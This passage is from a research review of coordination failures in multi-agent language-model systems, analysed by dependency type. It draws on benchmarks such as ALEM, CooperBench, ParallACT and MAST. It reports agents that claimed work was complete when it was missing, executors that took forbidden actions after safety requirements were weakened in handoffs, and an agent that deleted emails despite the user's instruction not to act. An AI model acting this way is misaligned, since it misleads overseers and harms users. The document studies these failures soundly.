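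The profit report is a less clear-cut case. The sales agent and the cost agent had to read changing data at the same moment, but only so that their figures would be consistent. A saved snapshot would remove this constraint, because the agents could read the same version at different times. A second live database would not help, because it would keep changing too. A developer can often remove such a constraint by changing the design.

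Activities that need several agents at once can also deadlock. One person may wait at the first log while the other waits at the second. Crowston describes a meeting as one activity that needs several people, which makes it similar to a meal that needs two forks.

### Acting in the same timestep

The most detailed evidence on simultaneous actions comes from ALEM, a survival game for three agents. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) cites Malone and Crowston's view of coordination and sorts the game's joint tasks by the time between agents' actions.

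- In a synchronous task, the gap is zero. Two or three agents must stand around the same tree, for example, face it, and chop in the same timestep. In the hard version, an agent that acts alone gets nothing. In the soft version, it can succeed alone, but the team earns a bonus for acting together.
- In a handover, one agent starts a task and another must finish it within a set window, which is 3 to 6 timesteps at the highest difficulty and 9 to 17 at the lowest.
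- In a long-range dependency, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that another uses much later to mine stone.

Arranging the tasks on a single scale hides the fact that synchronous tasks differ in kind from the others. In a handover, however short the gap, the second agent can see that the first has acted, whereas agents in a synchronous task must all commit before seeing what the others do. In coordination theory, handovers and long-range tasks are producer–consumer dependencies, and only synchronous tasks have a simultaneity constraint.

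Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models in teams of three identical agents, running each model 10 or 20 times at each of three difficulty levels. Handovers were easier than hard synchronous tasks, on which the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 18% of the available reward and the next best earned 9%. Joint construction was harder still, because agents had to collect materials before meeting at the site. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% on joint construction, and no other model earned more than 2%.

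Timing is only one reason for the low scores on synchronous tasks. The agents also have to agree on a target and walk to different sides of it. Scoring matters too, because the game rewards each achievement once per run, and only two of its 93 achievements are named for handovers, both of which teams can reach early. The hard synchronous achievements include mining iron, diamonds and rubies together, which requires much better tools. A team that is equally good at both kinds of task would therefore probably still score higher on handovers.

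A team can play well and still score low. Three of the researchers played as a team for up to two hours at the highest difficulty and earned 18.9% of the reward for joint tasks, though they got through only 455 of the 10,000 timesteps. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5%.

Other results show more clearly that coordination was a separate difficulty. At the highest level, GPT-5.4 came second among the models on ordinary tasks, with 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% on joint ones. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, earned 12.8% on ordinary tasks when it played alone and 7.3% as part of a team in the full game. The comparison with solo play is not entirely fair, because agents in the full game succeed only 10% of the time at actions outside their role.

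Agents also have to recognise that a task needs several of them. Gemma earned 0.7% on joint tasks when its instructions explained only the ordinary game. It earned 8.8% when it also received the rules for joint actions and a note beside each target, for example stating how many agents a tree required.

Messages were just as important. Without them, Gemini's score on joint tasks fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. In one run, Gemini named a tree, assigned each agent a side of it, and told everyone to wait until the whole team was ready. ALEM agents can send only one message per timestep, but they can talk for many timesteps before they act. One message per timestep was too little in DPBench, where five philosophers can deadlock on their first move.

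Philosophers avoid deadlock by acting differently from each other, while ALEM agents often have to do the same thing at once, which should be easier for identical agents. All six mixed teams tested did worse on joint tasks than the same models did in uniform teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. This is consistent with identical agents having an advantage, but six teams are too few to confirm it, and agents in mixed teams may instead have trouble understanding each other's messages.

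So far, the evidence that agents fail to act simultaneously comes from a game, ALEM. It waits for every agent's choice before moving to the next timestep, so agents only have to choose the right step to act simultaneously. Agents in ordinary software run at different speeds and would find this harder, but they also need it less often, because a developer who wants two changes to take effect together can usually have one program make both. This may be why the accounts from Cursor and OpenClaw describe agents blocking each other but no failures to act at the same moment.

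## Duplicated work and parts that do not fit: common-output dependencies

Agents that contribute to one result can interfere with each other even when no resource is scarce. This happens in three cases, each with its own remedy.

| Case | Example | How to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce the same thing | Two agents run the same web search | Assign the work clearly, or check for duplicates before starting |
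| Agents produce overlapping things | Two agents rewrite the same line of code that sorts a list, one to ignore capital letters and the other to allow descending order | Negotiate a version that does both |
| Agents produce parts that must work together | One agent writes a function that returns a list, and another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure | Agree on the interface |

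The two coding examples come from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Crowston treats the second and third cases as one, but separating them is useful for agents because two agents that have agreed on an interface can otherwise work alone, while two agents that need the same line have to agree on the line itself. Overwriting a file that was never meant to combine both agents' work still counts as contention.

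### Searching for the same thing twice

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes a case of duplicated work. A lead agent splits a user's question among subagents, which search the web in parallel. At first, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

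The subagents could not coordinate with each other, so only the lead agent could have prevented this. The engineers rewrote its prompt so that every subagent receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. They also told the lead agent to use one subagent to find a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Early versions had started as many as 50 for simple questions.

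The post has no figures on how much duplication this removed, but it does explain why duplication is wasteful. The engineers believe that a team does better than one agent mainly because it can use more tokens, and a repeated search uses up tokens without covering anything new. Their teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Boundaries set in advance may not be enough, because research raises unexpected questions. A shared list of searches, which each subagent checks before starting a new one, would then serve the same purpose as the database of known bugs at the company Crowston studied.

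### Redundancy and waste

Developers sometimes want two agents to do the same work so that a later step can compare the results, take a vote or choose the better one. For the profit report, a developer could have two agents calculate revenue separately so that the writer can compare their figures. Fetching the region table twice was wasteful because no later step used both copies.

Voting helps when agents make different mistakes. If three agents each have an independent 80% chance of being right, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the real gain is usually smaller.

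Choosing the better result only works if the judge can recognise it. *CooperAgents* (CooperBench, 2026) reports a test in which a team did ten coding tasks twice and a language model judge picked which version to submit. The team passed five tasks, the same as with a single attempt, at twice the cost. One task that had failed now passed, but in another the judge picked a version that failed. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the judge did not have the hidden tests, so it had to be about as good at judging code as the agents were at writing it.

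### Changes that work alone and fail together

ParallACT, the benchmark in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tests the other two cases separately. It has 155 pairs of coding requests that could have come from two developers who don't know of each other. In 85 pairs, both requests require changes to the same code, and simply combining the changes fails. The researchers call these pairs contradictory, although a joint solution always exists. In the other 70, the agents write separate parts that need a common interface.

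| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8, overlapping changes | Claude Opus 4.8, separate parts | Open-weight models, overlapping changes | Open-weight models, separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request, but when their changes overlapped, the merged program typically met only one of the two requests. When agents took turns, each continuing from the other's result, they succeeded in about half of the tasks.

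Telling agents that a partner existed made no significant difference, and letting them send messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents discussed the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did something else.

The researchers selected pairs of requests that clash or depend on each other, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tried to find out how often it occurs with code changes that pass their tests separately and merge without conflict, but fail once combined. In their example, one agent speeds up a price service by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once directly in the database, without deleting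 the copies. After the merge, a customer can see a price of 100 when the price in the database is already 80.

Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of changes that developers had made to Django and had coding agents redo them. Only 1 of 834 runs failed because the two changes were combined. An earlier count was much higher, mostly because they had run more tests on the merged code than on each change alone. The pairs came from code that people had already reviewed, and the researchers excluded any that conflicted when merged, so the result doesn't measure how often agents' work clashes before review.

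They also built tasks in which a Django helper function changed while GPT-5.5 was writing code that used it. In these tasks, 105 of 108 runs failed. Under the earlier rule for interfaces, these are usability failures because the function already existed, but they are a useful comparison for ParallACT. A short message describing the finished change, which a script generated and which was complete and correct, prevented the failure in 82% of runs. Agents working on unfinished code would have to write such a message themselves, and ParallACT suggests that they seldom manage to coordinate this way.

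### CooperBench with newer models

CooperBench (2026), a report from the benchmark's own project, has results for GPT-5.5 from May 2026 on nearly all of its 652 tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two peers with a shared Git repository | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent with both features | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and a shared scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

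The difference between the peers and the single agent is small enough to be due to chance. In two tests on 50 tasks, the peers did better once (28 to 24) and worse once (25 to 27). The led team's advantage is also modest, and its success rate drops to 60% if its 16 missing runs are counted as failures. The led team was also no faster than one agent, because the lead spent about two minutes combining their changes and testing the result after the member had finished.

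A further report from CooperBench measured how parts of the arrangement affected results on 50 tasks. The team with a lead passed 31, compared with 24 for a single agent and 13 for two peers who could only send messages. Without the scratchpad, which the agents used to exchange code, the team passed 15, and without the task list it passed 20, both fewer than the single agent. Removing a set of rules that had the lead press the member to mark items as done raised the team's score to 35.

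### The original experiments

Khatua and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2026 and tested models that are now old. Its tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages and combine 199 small features, averaging 52 changed lines each. For each group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that the features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict when merged.

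The detailed success rates for pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 are slightly above the 25% mentioned earlier.

| Model | One agent | Two agents without messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues add two controls that rule out simpler explanations. The first uses only tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone, and the best models still failed about half of these when working in pairs. In the second, human pairs working under the same constraints solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for agents.

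On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the drop may be due to the amount of work, since more features have to pass if each agent adds one. If each feature passed independently at the rate the two-agent result implies, three would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are clearly lower, although the tasks came from only three groups of features.

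### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts with most models, but it did not significantly change success rates. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs whose first message stated a plan and in 51.5% of other runs. Agents that plan early may differ in other ways, so the plan may not explain the whole gap.

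One reason is that the evaluation software could resolve many of these conflicts automatically. After a standard merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The software then tried keeping both agents' text wherever their edits conflicted, and the pass rate rose to about 27% with or without messages.

The other reason is what the agents talked about. In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in page templates. The function groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The other had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy. It then told its partner that the case-sensitive option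 was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

Duplication does more damage here than in Crowston's example of a bug fixed twice, because merging code replaces one version with the other, and the worse version may be the one kept. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a run in which one agent warned its partner not to add the first agent's data type along with its own. The partner said it would add both. Its copy of the first agent's type was wrong, and the tests failed.

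The article attributes this to a lack of social sense, since a human colleague would hardly ignore such a warning. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required agents to prevent any merge conflict, and an agent can try to do that by writing its partner's part as well.

In 32% of tasks, the two GPT-5.5 peers with a shared repository submitted identical code. The project's report says they had copied each other until only one feature was left, but that can't be true of all the peers. In another 56% of tasks, the agents' changes conflicted and the software used only the first agent's code. If the code used in both groups of tasks had always lacked a feature, at most 13% of tasks could have passed, but 51% did. Many agents must therefore have submitted code that contained both features, as a single agent working alone would.

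### The ten symptoms by type of dependency

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 assign a main symptom to each failed run. Human experts agreed with its choice in 48 of 50 cases. The right-hand column is an interpretation based on the study's definitions and examples.

| Symptom | Share | What happens | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | 33.2% | Both agents write the same functionality | Common output, same thing |
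| Divergent architecture | 29.7% | Design decisions are incompatible, even if the merge is clean | Common output, overlapping or separate parts |
| Repetition | 14.7% | Status messages add little new information | None |
| Unresponsiveness | 8.7% | A direct question gets no answer | Producer–consumer, transfer |
| Unverifiable claims | 4.3% | An agent reports a change that its partner cannot check | Producer–consumer, usability |
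| Broken commitment | 3.7% | A change that an agent reported as finished is missing | Producer–consumer, nothing to transfer |
| Dependency access | 1.7% | The merged parts interact badly, for example by each trying to load the other first | Common output, separate parts |
| Placeholder misuse | 1.5% | Agents agree on how to connect their code but apply the agreement differently | Common output, separate parts |
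| Parameter flow | 1.3% | One agent writes code for an interface that the other is changing | Producer–consumer, usability |
| Timing dependency | 1.1% | Agents agree on an order of steps that the merged program does not keep | Common output, overlapping |

Common-output dependencies account for 67% of the symptoms and producer–consumer dependencies for 18%. The remaining 15% is repetition, which describes poor messages without showing what the agents failed to coordinate.

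A "timing dependency" concerns the order of steps inside the program, not the order in which the agents work, so it is not a form of precedence despite its name. In the published example, a program should rotate a photo and then crop it, but the code for rotating was missing after the merge.

The benchmark's design largely explains why common-output dependencies dominate. Every task has two features in overlapping code. The agents work in separate copies of the code, which removes most competition for files, and the researchers divided the work themselves, so no agent could split it badly. The judge also classified a failure as a coordination failure only if the agents' conversation contained evidence of one. A clash that neither agent mentioned would normally count as a programming error, so the shares may underestimate failures in which neither agent recognised the dependency.

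### Causes that cut across the types

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and found three kinds of cause. Failures of expectation, their term for the ignored announcements described earlier, account for 42%. Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that its work was complete, but the merged code did not contain the check. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as when an agent never answered its partner's question about which approach to take.

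These causes don't correspond to types of dependency. Broken commitments and unverifiable claims make up only 8% of symptoms, yet commitment was the cause in 32% of the runs the researchers read. Even allowing for the small sample, many broken promises must be listed in the table as other symptoms, probably overlapping work or incompatible designs. The causes are therefore a competing way to classify the same failures.

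Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the expectation failures. Developers train models to look for evidence for what they read, but an agent can't inspect its partner's separate copy and has to rely on what the partner reports.

Successful runs used some of the mechanisms from the start of this section, though rarely. Some pairs divided the features and both agents confirmed the split. Others claimed exact ranges of lines in a shared file. In one negotiation, an agent offered two complete plans, each specifying who would add which class and who would edit the shared list of exports, so its partner only had to choose. Exact ranges prevent collisions, but as the Jinja example shows, the edits themselves can still be wrong.

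### Building on finished code

An alternative is to let the second agent start from the first one's finished work. *CooperAgents* tested this with GPT-5.5 on 14 tasks whose features share an especially large amount of code. Agents working in sequence passed five tasks, the same number as a single agent, and agents working in parallel passed two. The second agent in a sequence often broke the first one's feature. Requiring each agent to leave a small test of its own feature, which later agents had to run and keep passing, raised the number of tasks passed from five to eight.

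The gain did not carry over to other tasks. The score fell from nine to eight on another 14 tasks and from five to four on a mixed set of ten. Across all 38 tasks, the tests raised the score only from 19 to 20. The researchers had also found the problem in the same 14 tasks on which the remedy worked, and they ran each arrangement once. The evidence against working in parallel is somewhat stronger. In 7 of 28 tasks, parallel agents broke something that a single agent got right, while agents working in sequence never did.

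Working in sequence gives up the time that parallel agents could save. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) instead proposes a planner that gives agents separate areas of the code and merges their changes in order of dependency. CooperBench similarly divided its 14 tasks by region of code, but 12 of the merges still conflicted. The researchers concluded that a planner would need to know which lines each agent will change, which becomes clear only once the code is written.

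A later design of theirs starts the agents in parallel and has them work in sequence if their changes don't merge. It switched to sequential work in all 20 benchmark runs, but took about half as long on a simple task with separable parts. However, it only checks for conflicts in the text, so it would accept the two changes to the price service.

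## Goals lost when a task is divided: task–subtask dependencies

Agents can all finish their parts of a task and still miss its goal, because the parts together leave out something the user asked for. This failure of the task–subtask dependency is easier to overlook than the clashes in CooperBench. Incompatible pieces of code usually fail a test once someone merges them, but the result may look complete even when a requirement never reached any agent.

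### Conditions for a sound division

Malone and Crowston list choosing the goal and dividing it as the ways to manage this dependency, but don't define a good division. It has to meet three conditions:

- The subtasks cover the whole goal.
- The constraints on the subtasks add up to the constraints on the whole.
- Someone compares the combined result with the original request.

Subtasks need coverage and matching constraints to achieve the goal together. The final comparison is a safeguard, because orchestrators make mistakes and some constraints cannot be divided in advance.

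Suppose a user wants a workshop for 40 people, with a room, lunch and invitations. The workshop can cost at most €5,000, and guests in wheelchairs must be able to attend all of it. The orchestrator gives out two assignments.

| Agent | Assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venue agent | Book a wheelchair-accessible room for 40 people, for at most €3,000 | An accessible room for €2,900 |
| Catering agent | Arrange lunch for 40 people, for at most €2,500 | Lunch for €2,400 in a restaurant up a flight of stairs |

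Both agents do what the orchestrator asked, but nobody sends the invitations, the workshop goes over budget at €5,300, and some guests can't get to lunch. The missing invitations are a gap in coverage. The other two problems are in the constraints. The agents' spending limits add up to €5,500, which is also over budget, and the orchestrator told only one agent that some guests use wheelchairs.

Write *R* for the requirements of the whole task and *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ for those of the subtasks. The constraints add up if

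*R*₁ ∧ *R*₂ ∧ … ∧ *R*ₙ ⇒ *R*,

which means that any results that meet all the subtasks' requirements also meet the original ones. Limits of €3,000 and €2,000 would do this for the budget. The agents could then work without talking to each other, which is the situation Ju has in mind when claiming that task–subtask dependencies need no coordination. A rule that lunch must be within five minutes' walk of the room is harder to divide, because it depends on both choices. The orchestrator can have one agent choose first, or check the distance afterwards.

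A spending limit is also a shared resource, so the overspending could fit two types. The earlier rule classifies a failure by the first badly managed dependency. Here the plan allowed too much before anyone spent anything, so this is a task–subtask failure. If the limits had been right and the caterer had exceeded its own, it would be a shared-resource failure.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives a forecasting example of a joint constraint. One model estimated the probability of a statement at 0.84, and another estimated the probability of its negation at 0.89. Either number could be right, but the two should add up to 1. The inconsistency can't be detected from either answer alone.

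Researchers have tried to measure coverage automatically. *STaD* (2026) breaks reasoning problems into steps and tests whether a model can find the final answer from the steps and their answers, without seeing the question. The model succeeded on 87.5% to 99.3% of problems, depending on the dataset. This test would reveal a missing requirement if leaving it out changed the answer, but it only works for tasks with a known answer. *OrchBench* (2026) scores orchestrators' plans in simulation. It deducts points if the subtasks contain less than 35% of the request's keywords or lack a required kind of step, such as analysis or delivery. It can detect branches of work that never reach the final report, but a plan that dropped "excluding returns" from the profit report would probably pass.

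### Dividing a goal and discovering one

An orchestrator starts with a goal and divides it into subtasks. In 1994, Malone and Crowston expected a computer system's goals to be divided either by a programmer or by a planning program that was given the prerequisites and effects of every available step. Such a program can check that its steps together achieve the goal. An orchestrator built on a language model usually writes its assignments in ordinary prose, which doesn't allow this check.

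Models divide simple tasks well. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split arithmetic problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*), and in a sample of 40 it found all the expected intermediate results. But when the researchers made an instruction in a chain of calculations ambiguous, only 9 of 30 runs ended with the right answer, and only 3 of 30 did with the more capable Opus 4.8. These are small samples of artificial tasks, but they suggest that a correct plan is of little use if the assignments are unclear. *SwarmBench* (2026) therefore scores orchestrators separately on dividing a task, delegating the parts and combining the results, and finds that models differ in which of these they do well.

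In Malone and Crowston's bottom-up case, people notice that their existing work could serve a new goal with small additions, as when they form an interdisciplinary research group. Because nobody derived the activities from the goal, they probably omit some of what it requires from the start, and the main work is to find what to add.

The company whose departments each automate their own part of hiring is in this position. Its agents produce a contract, an account and a payroll entry. Together these nearly achieve a goal that no department set, that new employees can start work on their first day. Someone still has to notice this goal and add what is missing, such as a check that the account exists by that day. Malone and Crowston point out that people are often more committed to a goal they found themselves, but there is little reason to expect this of agents. The experiments described below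 all start with a given goal, so they provide no evidence on this case.

A division can also suit a goal other than the current one. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied methods that adapt a team's roles and connections to a set of training questions. With one method, a team adapted to true-or-false questions answered 72.5% of such questions correctly, but only 0.6% of questions about court decisions. A team adapted to the legal questions answered 63.5% of them correctly with the same model. In one trace, the last agent answered a multiple-choice question with "True". The second method was less fragile. Its team adapted to true-or-false questions scored 38.2% on the legal questions, compared with 61.7% for the team adapted to them.

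### The word game in ChatDev

ChatDev is a multi-agent system that imitates a software company. Its agents have roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and work in pairs on design, code and tests. Cemri and colleagues asked it for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program chose its words from a fixed list. They then asked for a game "without having a fixed word bank" that picks a new word at random each day. The new program still used a fixed list and had new errors.

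The list was defensible at first because the original Wordle also had one, but it was no longer defensible once the request ruled it out. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how the system is designed to interpret requests.

In the prompts that Cemri and colleagues publish, ChatDev gives the customer's request to every role, including the programmer, the reviewer and the tester. The ban on a fixed list therefore probably reached every agent that could have acted on it. This suggests that the requirement was not lost in the division of work, although the case looks typical of that failure. The programmer disregarded the ban, and neither the reviewer nor the tester prevented the mistake, so the clear failure was in comparing the product with the request.

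Such comparisons were often superficial in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. Many verifiers only checked whether the code compiled or still contained notes about unfinished work. One unusable chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

The researchers then changed ChatDev in two ways and tested both versions on 32 requests for small programs, using GPT-4o. In one version, they rewrote the role descriptions and let only the more senior agent end a discussion. Previously, the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. In the other version, the agents kept revising the work until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review or they reached a maximum number of rounds.

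| Version of ChatDev | Successful programs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% |
| Clearer roles | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| Repeated review | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

The 15.6% gain the paper reports for repeated review is in percentage points, as the success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The number of successful programs rose by 62.5%.

The paper's main text attributes this gain to a check against the task's high-level objective, but the appendix describes the repeated rounds of review. The chief technology officer also has the customer's request and could compare the program with it. But the extra rounds also gave the team more attempts, and the experiment can't show whether the comparison or the extra attempts helped. The gain of five programs out of 32 could also be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the same change raised the success rate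 only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

### Constraints lost in delegation

Several studies from 2026 track individual requirements as they pass through a team of agents, and they are better evidence than the word game. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for cases where a safety constraint no longer governs what the agents do, even though each agent may seem to comply and a summary may still include the constraint. The studies below concern teams that work for one user, though a mandate can also change as it passes between agents with different owners.

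*Governance at the Boundary* (2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of dividing a task. It compares a single agent with an orchestrator and subagents, keeping the task and the model the same. Its 100 tasks are variants of the checks that banks make on customers to prevent money laundering, with ten policy rules that a program can verify. With a 32-billion-parameter model, 56% to 85% of the facts relevant to these rules were lost or weakened between agents, compared with only 3% to 6% with GPT-4.1-mini.

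*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the single agent lost none of these facts with the 32-billion-parameter model. This is not very surprising, because a single agent has no handoff at which to lose them. The difference between the two models is more informative because it shows that a team's losses depend heavily on which model writes the assignments.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a requirement weakens during a handoff. In every run, a reviewer with full information finds a reason not to proceed, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A model then writes a handoff, and an executor that can't see the full policy chooses an action. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The table shows four of the conditions.

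| Handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete finding passed on | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, but in a fixed format | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

In a typical case, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that was no reason to miss the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

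These rates don't show how often requirements weaken in ordinary use. The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the requirement, and a model simulated all the compression steps in a single response. The executor also had instructions not to let a mere caveat stop it, which makes forbidden actions more likely.

The repair experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to two executors, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. That rate fell to 0% when the researchers restored four pieces of information: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop was enough, while restoring only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. An agent evidently needs to know that a condition is binding, as well as what the condition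 is.

When a reviewer's finding is weakened before it reaches an executor, the failure is a producer–consumer failure of usability. The failure is task–subtask when the orchestrator weakens the user's requirement while writing the assignments, though the weaker wording can do the same damage in both cases.

Constraints seem most likely to be lost when the orchestrator assigns subtasks. *MasDrift* (2026) gave 600 harmless tasks to teams with different structures, and the user's constraint most often disappeared at the first handoff. Comparing every high-impact action with the original request worked and only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed, whereas relying on the agents to pass the constraint down did not. The successful remedy is the comparison described in the conditions above, made before each important action instead of once at the end.

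*Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested 72 restrictions on how agents may use information, such as "Only tell the coordinator I am unavailable", across 36 scenarios. According to Chen, Zhu and colleagues, the handoffs kept the facts but dropped the restrictions, and a structured format was not reliably better than free text.

A program can also make the final comparison, but it needs a correct list of requirements. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a team in which only the orchestrator reads the user's request. Two workers each propose some of the settings for a task, and another agent combines their proposals. Every requirement tested involves settings from both workers, so neither can satisfy it alone. In one arrangement, the orchestrator quotes each requirement word for word and adds a version that a program can check. If the combined decision fails the check, the program allows one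 correction before it refuses to act.

Without any attack on the system, decisions that broke a requirement got through in 11% to 17% of runs, depending on which of three small models the agents used. When the researchers gave the program a correct list with one of these models, Qwen3-8B, no such decision got through, so the remaining errors came from the orchestrator's list. With the other two models, an ordinary structured handoff had slightly fewer errors than the program, though the researchers did not test whether this difference was due to chance. A stricter check that the list was complete refused 46% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B.

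Delegation can be more reliable than this. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that delegated work matched its purpose at least 93.9% of the time. Even so, failures would accumulate over a long task. If a task had five independent delegations at exactly that rate, all five would match their purpose about 73% of the time (0.939⁵ ≈ 0.73).

### Telling a bad division from a bad request or model

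A system may lose a requirement because the request was ambiguous or because the model follows instructions badly. In either case, the division of work would not explain the loss.

To test for ambiguity, a developer can state the requirement explicitly and run the task again. Cemri and colleagues did this with the word game, and the second program still had the fixed list, so ambiguity doesn't explain that failure. The division is at fault when the orchestrator introduces ambiguity into a clear request, as with the vague assignments in the tests by Chen, Gu and colleagues.

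The developer can test the model with the solo baseline. If a single agent keeps the requirement and the team doesn't, the developer can check whether the team's assignments include it.

| Single agent | Worker's assignment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the requirement | Contains it | The model follows this instruction badly, or the request is unclear |
| Keeps the requirement | Does not contain it | The division lost it |
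| Keeps the requirement | Contains it | The worker ignored it, perhaps because its role or other messages distracted it |

If the single agent breaks the requirement and the assignment omits it, both explanations may be true, and fixing the assignment alone may not help.

In the word game, the assignment included the ban, but the published account mentions no run with GPT-4o alone. It is therefore unclear whether the model would have violated the ban on its own or whether working in a team caused the failure.

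*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* has stronger evidence, because its executors never chose a forbidden action when they received the complete finding. They could follow the instruction, so the failures came from the handoff. The outcome of a run is not enough to judge whether the handoff preserved the requirement. When the researchers left the damaged handoffs unchanged but told the executors to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The team usually acted correctly even though the handoff had weakened the requirement, and the next agent to use the same handoff might not be as careful.

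The test with a single agent has a weakness, because one agent can also lose a requirement during a long task when the software shortens its working memory to make room. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked for suggestions on which emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The summary left out this instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. The study tested 750 cases for each way of shortening the memory, and on one set of tasks no more than 28.6% of such instructions survived.

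In coordination theory, this is still a badly managed dependency, because the instruction has to pass from planning to execution even when one agent does both.

Single agents also struggle to meet many constraints at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews the history of TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip. GPT-4, now long obsolete, met individual constraints fairly often but met all of them in only 0.6% of plans. One cause was that agents lost track of the overall task while working on part of it.

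A single agent may break a requirement because it misunderstood it or because the requirement was no longer in its memory when it acted, so the developer has to check for both. For a fair comparison, either the task should be short enough that the software never has to shorten the agent's memory, or the original request should stay in memory throughout.

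## Comparison with MAST, the Berkeley failure taxonomy

A MAST failure mode describes what agents visibly did, such as repeating a step or ignoring a message, while a dependency type describes what they had to coordinate. MAST is a good test for the dependency types because Cemri and colleagues derived it from traces without using a theory of coordination. If the dependency types organise failures well, most of MAST's 14 modes should each fit one type.

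### How the taxonomy came about

Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks: HyperAgent, AppWorld, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, a toolkit for building conversations between agents. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without hypotheses and form categories as they read. The experts compared each failure with earlier ones and kept reading traces until they found no new kinds.

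Three annotators then tested the categories. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements for several hours, and added, merged or removed modes. The kappa of 0.88 comes from the final rounds. A later round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that were not used to develop MAST, gave a kappa of 0.79. This lower figure better indicates how well the definitions work on other systems, although the published set of human labels covers only 21 traces.

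OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels had agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces. The traces come from seven frameworks: 597 from AG2, 430 from MetaGPT, 330 from ChatDev, 195 from Magentic-One, and 30 each from HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus. More than 80% come from the first three, whose agents mostly answer exam-style questions or write small programs.

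### The 14 modes and their closest dependency types

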